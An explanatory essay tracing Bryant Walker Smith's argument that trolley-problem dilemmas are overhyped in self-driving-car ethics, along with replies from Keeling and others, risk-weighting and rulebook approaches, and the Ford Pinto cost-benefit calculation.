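# Bryant Walker Smith's critique of the trolley problem in the ethics of automated driving

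## How the trolley problem came to self-driving cars

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. Philosophers have argued over it since 1967. From about 2012, as Google and carmakers tested vehicles that could steer and brake themselves, writers began to adapt the problem to driving by asking whom the software should hit if a crash is unavoidable. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, was among the first to pose such a case for cars. Three years later, he argued that the question had drawn far too much attention.

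Smith earned a degree in civil engineering and worked as a transportation engineer before he became a lawyer. According to his University of South Carolina profile, *Bryant Walker Smith*, he taught the first law course devoted to automated driving, in 2012, and coauthored the levels of driving automation, which engineers and regulators use to classify these systems. He prefers the term "automated vehicle", meaning a vehicle whose hardware and software can do the driving.

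### What the problem was built to test

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, examined a principle that Catholics invoked in the debate over abortion. The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either as a goal or as a means to one. Foot tested the doctrine by comparing two cases. In the first, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, and the tram will kill five workmen on one or a single workman on the other.

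In each story, one person's death would save five others. Foot thought most people would tell the driver to steer toward the one man but would be appalled at the judge.

Under the doctrine, the cases differ because the judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped. Foot had once found arguments of this kind conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred another account, on which people have a strict negative duty not to injure others and a weaker positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help five, and the duty to help does not justify this.

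She also wrote that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. She deliberately set this uncertainty aside because she was asking whether intention matters in itself, and she could not answer that while one death was more certain than the other. The uncertainty would matter a good deal when her example was applied to self-driving cars.

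Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976 and reworked it in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985). There she contrasted the driver with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. She then replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. This change undoes Foot's solution, because a driver who does nothing kills five people, while a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought the bystander could throw it. She used the name "trolley problem" for the task of explaining why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. She later changed her mind about the bystander, and philosophers still disagree about whether she should have.

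Philosophers usually understand the trolley problem as the question of why our verdicts differ between two cases in which the harms are equal, as Lillehammer explains at the start of his edited volume, *The Trolley Problem*. Foot did not intend it as practical advice for drivers. Lillehammer also records a looser usage, in which the label covers any schematic thought experiment with a few actors, a few options and fixed outcomes. Most writers on cars adopted this looser usage, in which a trolley case is a thought experiment where an agent must choose between two actions with known outcomes, each of which harms someone.

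### Two trucks and a motorcyclist

In March 2012, when Smith was a fellow at Stanford, Google's test cars were attracting a lot of admiring press. His blog post that month, *Driving at Perfection*, began with three remarks attributed to people close to the Google project: that nothing would catch the car by surprise, that Google had designed its cars to avoid the situations that force people into last-minute value judgments, and that the car "always does the right thing". Smith acknowledged that the speakers had probably not meant to suggest that the cars and their designers were infallible, but the suggestion worried him.

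Part of his objection was technical. He noted that systems fail, as engineers and lawyers both know, and roughly estimated how far the cars would have to drive before anyone could call them safer than human drivers. For the moral part, he told a story. You are driving down a narrow mountain road between two big trucks when the brakes fail on the one behind you, and it rapidly gains speed. If you hold your course, the trucks will crush you. If you swerve right, you will go over a cliff, and if you swerve left, you will hit a motorcyclist. Smith asked what you would do or, more bluntly, "who dies?"

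This case is related to the tram case, but Smith used it differently. Two of the three options are fatal or nearly so for the driver, so the choice is between the driver's life and a stranger's, whereas Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander are in no danger. Smith needed only a counterexample to show that nobody could honestly promise that a car would always do the right thing, since people disagree about what the right thing is in this situation. He did not pair the case with a second one to isolate a principle.

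Smith acknowledged that such situations are rare and might become rarer. But he argued that automation changes who makes the judgment and when. A human driver reacts on the spot. With an automated vehicle, engineers, companies, regulators, lawyers or consumers may decide in advance, and they may do so without noticing, by leaving something out of the design. Smith therefore wanted his readers to take away two questions: how should the car balance the welfare of its occupants against that of everyone else, and "who should decide?"

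In the rest of the post, Smith described engineering as replacing one set of problems with another that the engineer hopes is smaller. His example was antilock brakes without electronic stability control, which lower the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the vehicle but may raise it for people inside. Choosing to fit an ordinary component can therefore shift risk from one group of people to another in everyday driving, without a dilemma like the one involving the cliff and the motorcyclist.

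### From a blog post to forty million decisions

Other writers soon proposed cases too. In November 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in the *New Yorker*, imagined a school bus in the path of an automated car on a bridge and asked whether the car should swerve at the risk of its owner's life. The website Boing Boing quoted the case that month in *Google's driver-less cars and robot morality* (2012). A reader commented that the scenario was "a rounding error" compared with the lives that an effective self-driving car would save. Smith made a similar argument two years later.

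The philosopher Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, presented the school bus case to readers of *Wired* in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (Lin, 2013). Your car detects an imminent head-on crash with a school bus on a narrow road, swerves into a ditch or a tree, and kills you. With about thirty children on the bus, Lin thought this was probably the right outcome. He was less sure that a machine should sacrifice you without your informed consent. He also pointed out that a carload of teenagers might play chicken with you because they knew your car would give way.

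Lin gave the bus only a small part of the article and spent more of it on a statistical puzzle: if automated vehicles save a net 16,000 lives a year, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Lin reported that Smith had tried a similar puzzle on his own audiences and found them largely untroubled as long as more people were saved than killed. Lin also thanked Smith for reading an earlier version of the article. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society later reposted Lin's *Wired* article under Smith's byline. The center's copy of *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay from *The Atlantic* that retells the trolley problem for a general audience, also carries Smith's byline, but it refers to Smith in the third person and appears to be Lin's too.

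Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, gave the bridge its most careful treatment. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, began from the premise that even a perfect automated vehicle will sometimes crash. A car boxed in at a red light can do nothing about a distracted truck driver coming up behind it. In his version of Marcus's case, an oncoming bus suddenly veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car has three options:

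- It can veer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no one else.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which results in a moderate crash for both vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely, nobody crashes. If it does not, the two vehicles collide at an offset, which carries a greater risk of injury than hitting the bus squarely.

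The third option sets this apart from a trolley case, since the car cannot know how it will turn out. Goodall therefore proposed that the software score each trajectory by a sum over its possible outcomes:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome given the trajectory. The best path has the lowest total. Estimating the probabilities is part of the hardest technical work. Assigning the severities is the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale months or years before the crash.

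Goodall credited the bridge case to Marcus and cited Smith for the mileage estimates, so the later cases can't all be traced to Smith's two trucks. Smith was early, but several other people had similar ideas. Goodall soon had misgivings about the coverage as well. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), he warned that the trolley problem could marginalize the whole field if the public came to think of it as the only ethical question about automated vehicles.

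The lawyer Jeffrey Gurney discussed another often-repeated case, which others had already described. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes harm will hit the one who took the precaution.

By then psychologists had started to poll the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys of US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants judged it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People in the later surveys mostly agreed and were happy for others to buy such a car, but for themselves they preferred one that would protect its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring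 cars to sacrifice their passengers. The researchers concluded that such a law might lead to more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology. They cautioned that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the country, and that their scenarios left out all uncertainty about what would happen.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team to build the Moral Machine, a website that dates from 2016, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* (2018). Visitors saw a car about to crash and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one scenario, the brakes fail and the car will kill either its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy) or two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Each session consisted of thirteen such accidents. Across sessions, the site varied nine factors,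 including age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives at stake, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The Moral Machine experiment did more than any other work to shape the public's view of the ethics of automated driving. Five years later, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues still found in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) that most discussion of the subject relied on variations of the trolley problem. Researchers have also used the experiment outside driving. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) put the same nine comparisons to language models, the software behind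 chatbots, and *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapted the scores of four countries to audit robots that run on such models.

### The question Smith kept getting

Smith returned to the subject in January 2015, before the surveys or the Moral Machine existed. The overconfidence that had provoked him in 2012 had largely gone. Engineers at Google and in the car industry now openly admitted that serious technical hurdles remained and that automated vehicles would never be perfect. But in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, Smith argued that the public, having accepted that automated vehicles would eventually kill people, now mistakenly thought that a paramount challenge was to decide exactly whom they should kill.

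Smith drew his evidence from his own experience. Late in 2014, journalists, regulators and academics asked him the "who to kill" question more than any other. An influential working group he belonged to, which he did not name, even briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles. These are one man's impressions, and people with that question would naturally call him. Still, the working group's view is significant because its members knew the field and were not seeking headlines. *Making Sure the Trolley Problem Doesn't Derail Life-Saving Innovation* (2015), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, responded sympathetically to the essay within the month, and its title recast Smith's complaint as a warning about delay.

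Smith described his case of the two trucks as a variation of the classic thought experiment. He stood by what he had used it to show, that there is not always a single right choice and that engineers should not presume to know it. He also doubted that the "thoughtful proponents" of the thought experiment had intended what came of it. He argued that such dilemmas are relevant to automated driving but "overhyped" compared with the other questions it raises, above all how safe the vehicles must be before they go on the market.

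## Smith's case against the trolley framing, and the replies

Smith's complaint that dilemmas are overhyped rests on four claims. He made them partly in the 2015 essay and partly in *The Trolley and the Pinto*, an article that the Texas A&M Law Review published in 2017:

1. Forced choices among victims should be rare, and careful driving will prevent or soften most of them.
2. An automated vehicle is neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.
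3. Trolley cases consider how bad a harm would be and leave out how likely it is.
4. Trolley cases begin at the crash and ignore the earlier choices of speed and distance that led to it.

These claims stand or fall separately. Someone who expects dilemmas to be common can still agree that they leave out probability.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling replies in detail to arguments of this kind in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He responds to papers by Goodall and by the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that challenged the relevance of trolley cases, and he argues against the view that such cases are "of little or no relevance" to the subject. He does not mention Smith, who made the weaker claim that dilemmas are relevant but get too much attention. Smith's claim could be true even if Keeling is right on every point, but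 Keeling's rebuttals bear on most of the reasons Smith gave for it.

### How often a car must choose a victim

Smith was predicting what would happen once automated vehicles could reliably replace human drivers in most conditions. Human mistakes such as speeding, texting and braking late contribute to the vast majority of crashes. A vehicle that avoids those mistakes should seldom face an emergency, and when it does, it can often stop or at least slow down. Smith hedged the prediction with "one hopes". He also conceded that some emergency systems, which brake or steer when a human driver fails to, might face dilemmas because they engage just before a crash. Carmakers were already selling such systems, which were saving lives even though nobody had solved the dilemmas.

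Himmelreich said in Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* that it is a mistake to treat unavoidable crashes as instances of the trolley problem. One of his reasons, as Keeling summarizes it, is that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a car moving too fast to escape one probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. The argument works best when the car's own speed creates the danger. It applies less well to Smith's story of the two trucks, in which the brakes fail on the truck behind and the vehicle in the middle can still steer.

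Events that are rare per mile can also add up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once in every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. The rate is invented, but the arithmetic shows that an event's rarity is not enough reason to ignore it. *All things equal*, a study of how experts on automated vehicles respond to trolley problems, makes the same point without a number. Smith's claim, however, was about priorities. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, so a thousand dilemmas would justify some engineering effort but would not be the main problem.

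Crash records give some idea of what goes wrong. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 crashes in California between 2014 and 2019 in which the vehicle had been driving itself until the collision or until a human took over. The vehicle was stopped in 41% of them and slowing down in another 10%. When someone else hits a stationary car, the car is usually not in a position to choose a victim.

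More recent data are consistent with this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that highly automated vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did in the same areas, and were rear-ended 40% less often. That difference fits Smith's reasoning, since a careful driver has more control over hitting the car in front than over being hit from behind.

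Henry Liu, an engineering professor who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test center, gives a more striking figure. The journalist David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes him as saying that "in like 95% of situations" where an automated vehicle has an accident or a disengagement, the situation is routine for humans. The article cites no study for the number, which seems to be Liu's spoken estimate. The number also includes disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving, often without a crash.

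Liu's word "routine" describes how easy the situation is for people. In the University of Michigan podcast interview *When will cars drive themselves?* (2024), he explained that each safety-critical situation is so uncommon that software has little data to learn from. His example was a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume at Halloween, whom the software may not recognize as a person. A human driver would have no trouble with this, and nobody has to decide whose life matters more.

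The worst case Zipper describes was also of this sort. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the curb, when it needed only to stay where it was. None of these figures measures how often a car has had to choose among victims, but they do suggest that misreading an ordinary scene is the more common failure.

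Keeling argues that trolley cases could be relevant even if automated cars never met them. Their absence from the road would make them irrelevant only if we could learn nothing from unreal situations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is a counterexample to that assumption. It treats gas particles as taking up no space, which is true of no real gas, yet it describes real gases well over a wide range of conditions. On his view, trolley cases similarly isolate the properties that make an act right or wrong.

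Keeling applies this to the proposal that avoiding harm should be a car's main safety goal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle can brake and let the skidding motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

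This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses trolley cases merely because they are unrealistic. But the analogy with physics has a weakness, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one, while philosophers have no comparable way to check whether a verdict about certain death still holds when death is only a remote possibility.

### What the car cannot know or do

A trolley case stipulates who is on each track and what will happen to them. Smith asked how an automated vehicle could immediately know what another driver will do, how many people are in the next car and what condition they are in, or how much harm a maneuver will cause. Emergency braking systems sometimes miss real objects or detect ones that do not exist. He argued that such uncertainty could keep the car from carrying out an ethical choice even if engineers had settled it in advance.

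In Goodall's example, a car must decide whether to change lanes when its software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. The consequences of a collision are no easier to predict, because they depend on the people inside the vehicles. Goodall cites findings that a drunk occupant is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. The car also cannot make its tires grip an icy road or make another driver give way.

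Engineers can model this predicament as a partially observable Markov decision process. The vehicle cannot directly observe the true state of the road, so the software assigns probabilities to the possible states and looks for the action with the best expected result. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that anyone who understands this mathematics will find many other design choices far more morally important than trolley cases.

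Keeling's largest concession is that the objection is decisive against using trolley cases in what he calls collision optimization algorithms. Some philosophers have designed these algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the actions that the car may perform. Derek Leben's version compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and selects the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling sees no reason to assume that a car would know how many people were involved, let alone their chances of survival. He also accepts Himmelreich's point that such algorithms need explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly rely on neural networks that learn from data.

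He defends another use of trolley cases by distinguishing a method of deciding from an account of what makes a decision right. A utilitarian may believe that the best act is whichever produces the most welfare, and also that people do better by cultivating kindness than by calculating. Similarly, trolley cases could help designers understand what matters without giving the car a procedure to follow.

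Keeling's example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Roughly, it permits turning a trolley away from five people and toward one, because the turn itself saves the five, but forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, because his death would be a means of saving them. Keeling wants engineers and philosophers to consider such principles together during design, though he does not show what an engineer would build differently as a result. Smith could accept this role for trolley cases, since he addressed his own mountain road story to designers.

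### Harm without probability

In *The Trolley and the Pinto*, Smith objected that a trolley case compares harms alone, whereas a driver has to compare risks. The risk of an action a is the kind of sum that Goodall used to score trajectories, with the probability pᵢ(a) of each possible harm multiplied by its severity hᵢ(a):

R(a) = Σ pᵢ(a) · hᵢ(a)

Smith illustrated the idea with a vehicle merging onto a freeway. The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

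| Action | Severity of harm | Probability | Contribution to risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merge now | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Merge now | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Wait | 20 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 |

The total risk is 1.2 for merging and 0.8 for waiting, so the car should wait. The two actions tie on worst possible harm, because either might cause a harm of 1,000. Someone who looked only at probability would merge, because if at most one of the harms can occur, merging leads to some harm 2.1% of the time and waiting 3.02%.

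A small change in the estimated probability would also reverse the answer. If the chance of the severe harm from merging were below 0.06% instead of 0.1%, merging would become the better choice. Engineers may struggle to estimate the probability precisely enough to tell these apart.

Smith's real-world example was a crash in Mountain View, California, in February 2016. A Google test car had moved to the right side of a wide lane, where sandbags blocked its way. As it edged back toward the middle, a city bus approached from behind. The software predicted that the bus would yield, but the bus kept going and the car struck its side at low speed. Nobody was hurt. The crash involved a wrong prediction about another driver, not a choice between victims. It also shows a limit of the risk formula, because multiplying by the wrong probability gives the wrong risk.

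Goodall reproduces a similar calculation from a Google patent. A car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light could change lanes to see better. The patent assigns hitting a pedestrian a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing useful information from a camera has a severity of only 10 but a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. Goodall cautions that the values are only examples, but they show how a grave but unlikely harm can receive the same penalty as a minor but more likely one.

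Nyholm and Smids drew a stronger conclusion from the role of risk, namely that reasoning about it differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car has a degree of belief cr(ωᵢ) in each way the world might be, such as the pedestrian stepping out or staying put. A utility function u gives the moral value of the outcome xᵢ that an action would have in that world, and the best action maximizes

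Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Keeling says that trolley cases concern only u, the value of an outcome. In his view, they help us work out what makes an outcome better or worse, which we have to know before we can calculate an expected value. Another complaint is that trolley cases omit things like who caused the crash, or what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling similarly replies that those may matter too, but they do not make the difference between killing and letting die matter less.

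Keeling's answer to Nyholm and Smids is persuasive and compatible with what Smith said. Someone must assign values to the harms, such as 1,000 and 10, before the merge calculation can start. But Keeling's division of labor may be too neat. Goodall notes that people will spend far more to rescue trapped miners than officials would spend to prevent the same number of statistical deaths. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. If he is right, a value taken from a case of certain death could mislead when the danger is one in a hundred thousand. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that he might be able to include this adjustment, but the trolley case would not supply it.

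Replacing trolley cases with a sum of risks also leaves open who should bear those risks. Goodall discusses another patent, in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car because hitting it would do less damage. This lowers total risk, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars have slightly more crashes, and nobody asked for their consent. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, likewise argue that replacing ethical theory with the concept of risk does not remove the moral assumptions. When the European Union regulated the metal bull bars on the front of cars, it shifted risk from pedestrians to the people inside the cars, reasoning that pedestrians are more vulnerable.

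### The choices before the crash

A trolley case begins when it is too late to stop. Smith objected in a 2017 article that the vehicle has by then chosen its speed and its distance from everyone else, and that these choices largely determine whether an emergency occurs.

Basic physics supports him, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose two cars begin braking equally hard at the same point, one from 30 miles an hour and the other from 40. The faster car will still be moving at about 26 miles an hour when it reaches the point where the slower one stops. Choosing to drive ten miles an hour slower can therefore turn a serious collision into a near miss without anyone having to rank the possible victims.

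Himmelreich came to a similar view through his work with engineers. The World Economic Forum (2018) published his account of lab meetings at Stanford. He had expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians, but the engineers wanted to talk about how a car should approach a crosswalk. A car that crawls past every crosswalk protects pedestrians and delays everyone behind it, so there is a moral choice even if nobody is about to die. Goodall adds that software repeats such choices across a whole fleet, so a slight imbalance in how much room it gives different people becomes a real difference in how many of them crash.

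In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich went further than Smith and called extreme situations "a distraction". He also thinks a society has to settle these questions politically, whereas in a trolley case one person gives a moral verdict. Keeling agrees that any solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority might favor an immoral rule. The point he is answering is closer to Smith's 2012 question, "who should decide?", than to any of the four claims. None of Keeling's rebuttals directly addresses the objection about earlier choices. He could say that trolley cases help to value the outcomes of driving faster or slower, but they would still not show how likely those outcomes are.

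Psychologists and philosophers have begun to study judgments about ordinary traffic. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, showed low-stakes scenes to 457 professional ethicists. In one, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision. On a ten-point scale of moral acceptability, good character raised the rating by 2.39 points on average and a good outcome by 1.05. Obeying the traffic rule made no significant difference overall.

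That last average combines two opposite results. Ethicists who watched the scenes on video preferred the driver who obeyed the rule, by 1.66 points, while those who read the same scenes as text preferred the driver who broke it, by 1.37. In a second study, 146 students watched scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, and this time obeying the rules and avoiding a collision each raised ratings by somewhat less than a point.

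Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car might convey something like character through smooth braking or courtesy at intersections. But all their drivers were human, and some were so cruel that their character may have overshadowed everything else. The reversal between text and video also gives reason to doubt that realistic scenes will yield more dependable answers than dilemmas do. For now, there is much less research on everyday driving than on trolley cases. Gibea and Uszkai, for example, write that the overwhelming majority of situations automated vehicles meet are mundane, but they rely on Himmelreich for this and give no count.

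### Whether the debate misleads the public

Smith believed that the attention to dilemmas had given people a false idea of the obstacles to automated driving. The 2023 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In November 2021 they recruited 406 people online and gave each person eight dilemmas in which a car could stay in its lane and hit pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. They randomly assigned participants to see the scenes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and to answer within 15 seconds or without a time limit. Participants could also say that they had no preference, which the Moral Machine did not allow.

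Participants chose to swerve in 62.5% of the 3,158 responses, chose to stay in the lane in 18.6%, and expressed no preference in the other 18.9%. A survey that forces a choice will therefore record some preferences that people do not have. Time pressure made participants slightly more likely to swerve, while the point of view had no clear effect.

The researchers then described automated vehicles in six ways and asked how likely participants were to use each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer dropped from 0.62 after a neutral description to 0.38 after one that emphasized crashes. It rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when the descriptions presented the benefits and compared the crash figures with those of human drivers. Everyone saw the descriptions in the same order, so the order may explain part of the change.

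Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that simplified dilemmas give people unrealistic expectations. Their experiment does not show this, because every participant answered the dilemmas before reading the descriptions, and no comparison group skipped the dilemmas. It shows that opinions about automated vehicles shift easily with how the facts are presented. They also cite an earlier study in which potential buyers considered ethical dilemmas the most important issue to address. That fits what Smith had heard from journalists and regulators, but it leaves open whether the trolley debate caused the worry or only gave people a way to express it.

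## What should guide the car instead, and the lesson of the Ford Pinto

A car must act in an emergency whether or not its designers have thought about dilemmas. In his 2015 essay, Smith suggested that designers weight a few general rules: slow down, avoid humans, avoid obstacles as they arise, and stay in the lane. A car following these rules has to recognize people and lane markings, but it does not have to count the passengers in the next vehicle or predict their injuries. Smith accepted that such rules would sometimes fail, because he thought a simpler approach would bring the larger benefits of automation sooner.

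Smith's own story of the two trucks suggests how the rules might fail. With a runaway truck behind, a cliff on the right and a motorcyclist on the left, the rules would probably keep the car in its lane, where the trucks would crush it. If "avoid humans" covers only the people outside the car, it has much the same effect as deciding that the motorcyclist's life matters more than the driver's, even though nobody made that decision. Smith's short list also gives no weights, so it does not settle what the car should do when two of the rules conflict.

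### Putting the rules in order

One solution is to rank the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described how they did this at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. In their system, a rule is a function that gives each outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still brake as hard as it can.

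A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that y violates more than x does.

Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
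|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second |
| c | No | Yes | No | Third |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The engineers put "do not get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. Between them are "stay in the lane" and "keep clear of obstacles", with neither above the other. This ranking makes path a the worst and puts c ahead of d, but it does not determine whether b is better than c. If the engineers rank the lane above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car leaves less room for anyone standing beside the obstacle. If they rank clearance above the lane, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car moves toward oncoming traffic.

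Censi and colleagues also tested an unavoidable crash. The car was moving at 9.5 meters a second when the software detected two vehicles about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly toward it. When one rule covered all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first case. The ranking determined which vehicle the car hit, even though the software did not compare the value of anyone's life.

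Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, defends a similar priority on legal grounds. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that a car owes a duty of care to everyone on the road. If another driver runs a red light, the car should do all it physically can to avoid that driver, but it should not swerve into a third person who has done nothing wrong. The car then doesn't have to compare injuries that it cannot predict. The person who made the mistake also bears most of the danger, which seems fair for a reckless driver but less so for a child who runs into the road.

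The rulebook in Censi and colleagues' production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They considered every priority open to discussion except human safety, which came first. They wanted governments, not engineers, to set the rankings that affect safety and liability after a public debate.

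The drawback of a strict ranking is that no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even a slight loss on a higher one. If the top rule counted every chance of hitting a pedestrian, however small, the car would never leave its parking space. Someone has to decide which chances are small enough to ignore, or how much delay to accept to avoid them.

### Three ways to weigh a cost

Smith took up this decision in *The Trolley and the Pinto*, which describes three ways for software to weigh the costs of an action. He had proposed replacing harm with risk, but he conceded in his annotated list of *Publications* that engineers might still be programming value judgments.

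The first is a confidence threshold, which is how sure the software must be that an action will end without harm before taking it. In the merge example, merging ends without harm 97.9% of the time and waiting 96.98%. A threshold of 97% would permit merging and forbid waiting, even though merging carries the greater risk. If the engineers instead counted only severe harm and required 99.95% confidence of avoiding it, waiting would pass, at 99.98%, and merging would fail, at 99.9%. The result depends on the threshold and the harms that someone chose to count.

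Engineers can also set weights, called cost factors, for different kinds of bad outcome. The risk was 1.2 for merging and 0.8 for waiting, so the car should wait. But waiting also delays the passengers. If the engineers add more than 0.4 for the delay, the car should merge. Adding 0.5, for example, raises the total for waiting to 1.3. Merging makes the severe harm five times as likely, and some of that danger falls on people in other cars, who gain nothing from the passengers' earlier arrival.

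Finally, the system can do the optimizing itself, for example by learning from records of human driving. Engineers then don't enter a value such as 0.5 themselves, but they still choose the goal and the data, and the data reflect the habits of the recorded drivers. Censi and colleagues recommend using this method to learn the minimum distance from obstacles, so that a car adapts to the local driving culture, with fixed safety rules ranked above whatever it learns. Where people usually pass close to parked cars, the car would presumably learn to do so too.

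A learned balance is also harder to inspect. One expert interviewed for *'That's just weird'*, a 2025 study of opinions about automated vehicles and decisions to kill, welcomed programming because it would "force us to really specify in code… what are our principles". Others disliked the idea of every car making the same decision. The public can examine explicit cost factors, and Smith expected that many people would object to them.

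### What Ford calculated

His evidence was the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in the United States around 1970. It became notorious for catching fire when another car hit it from behind, and for a memo in which Ford assigned a dollar value to human life.

The price was a value of a statistical life, the sum of money that a cost-benefit analysis assigns to preventing one expected death. It applies to small risks spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $2 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $200,000 to prevent one expected death. Ford's analysts used that figure. Mother Jones (1977) printed their calculation, which comes to this:

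| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The change would have cost almost three times as much as it saved. With the other figures unchanged, it would have broken even if each death had been valued at about $690,000.

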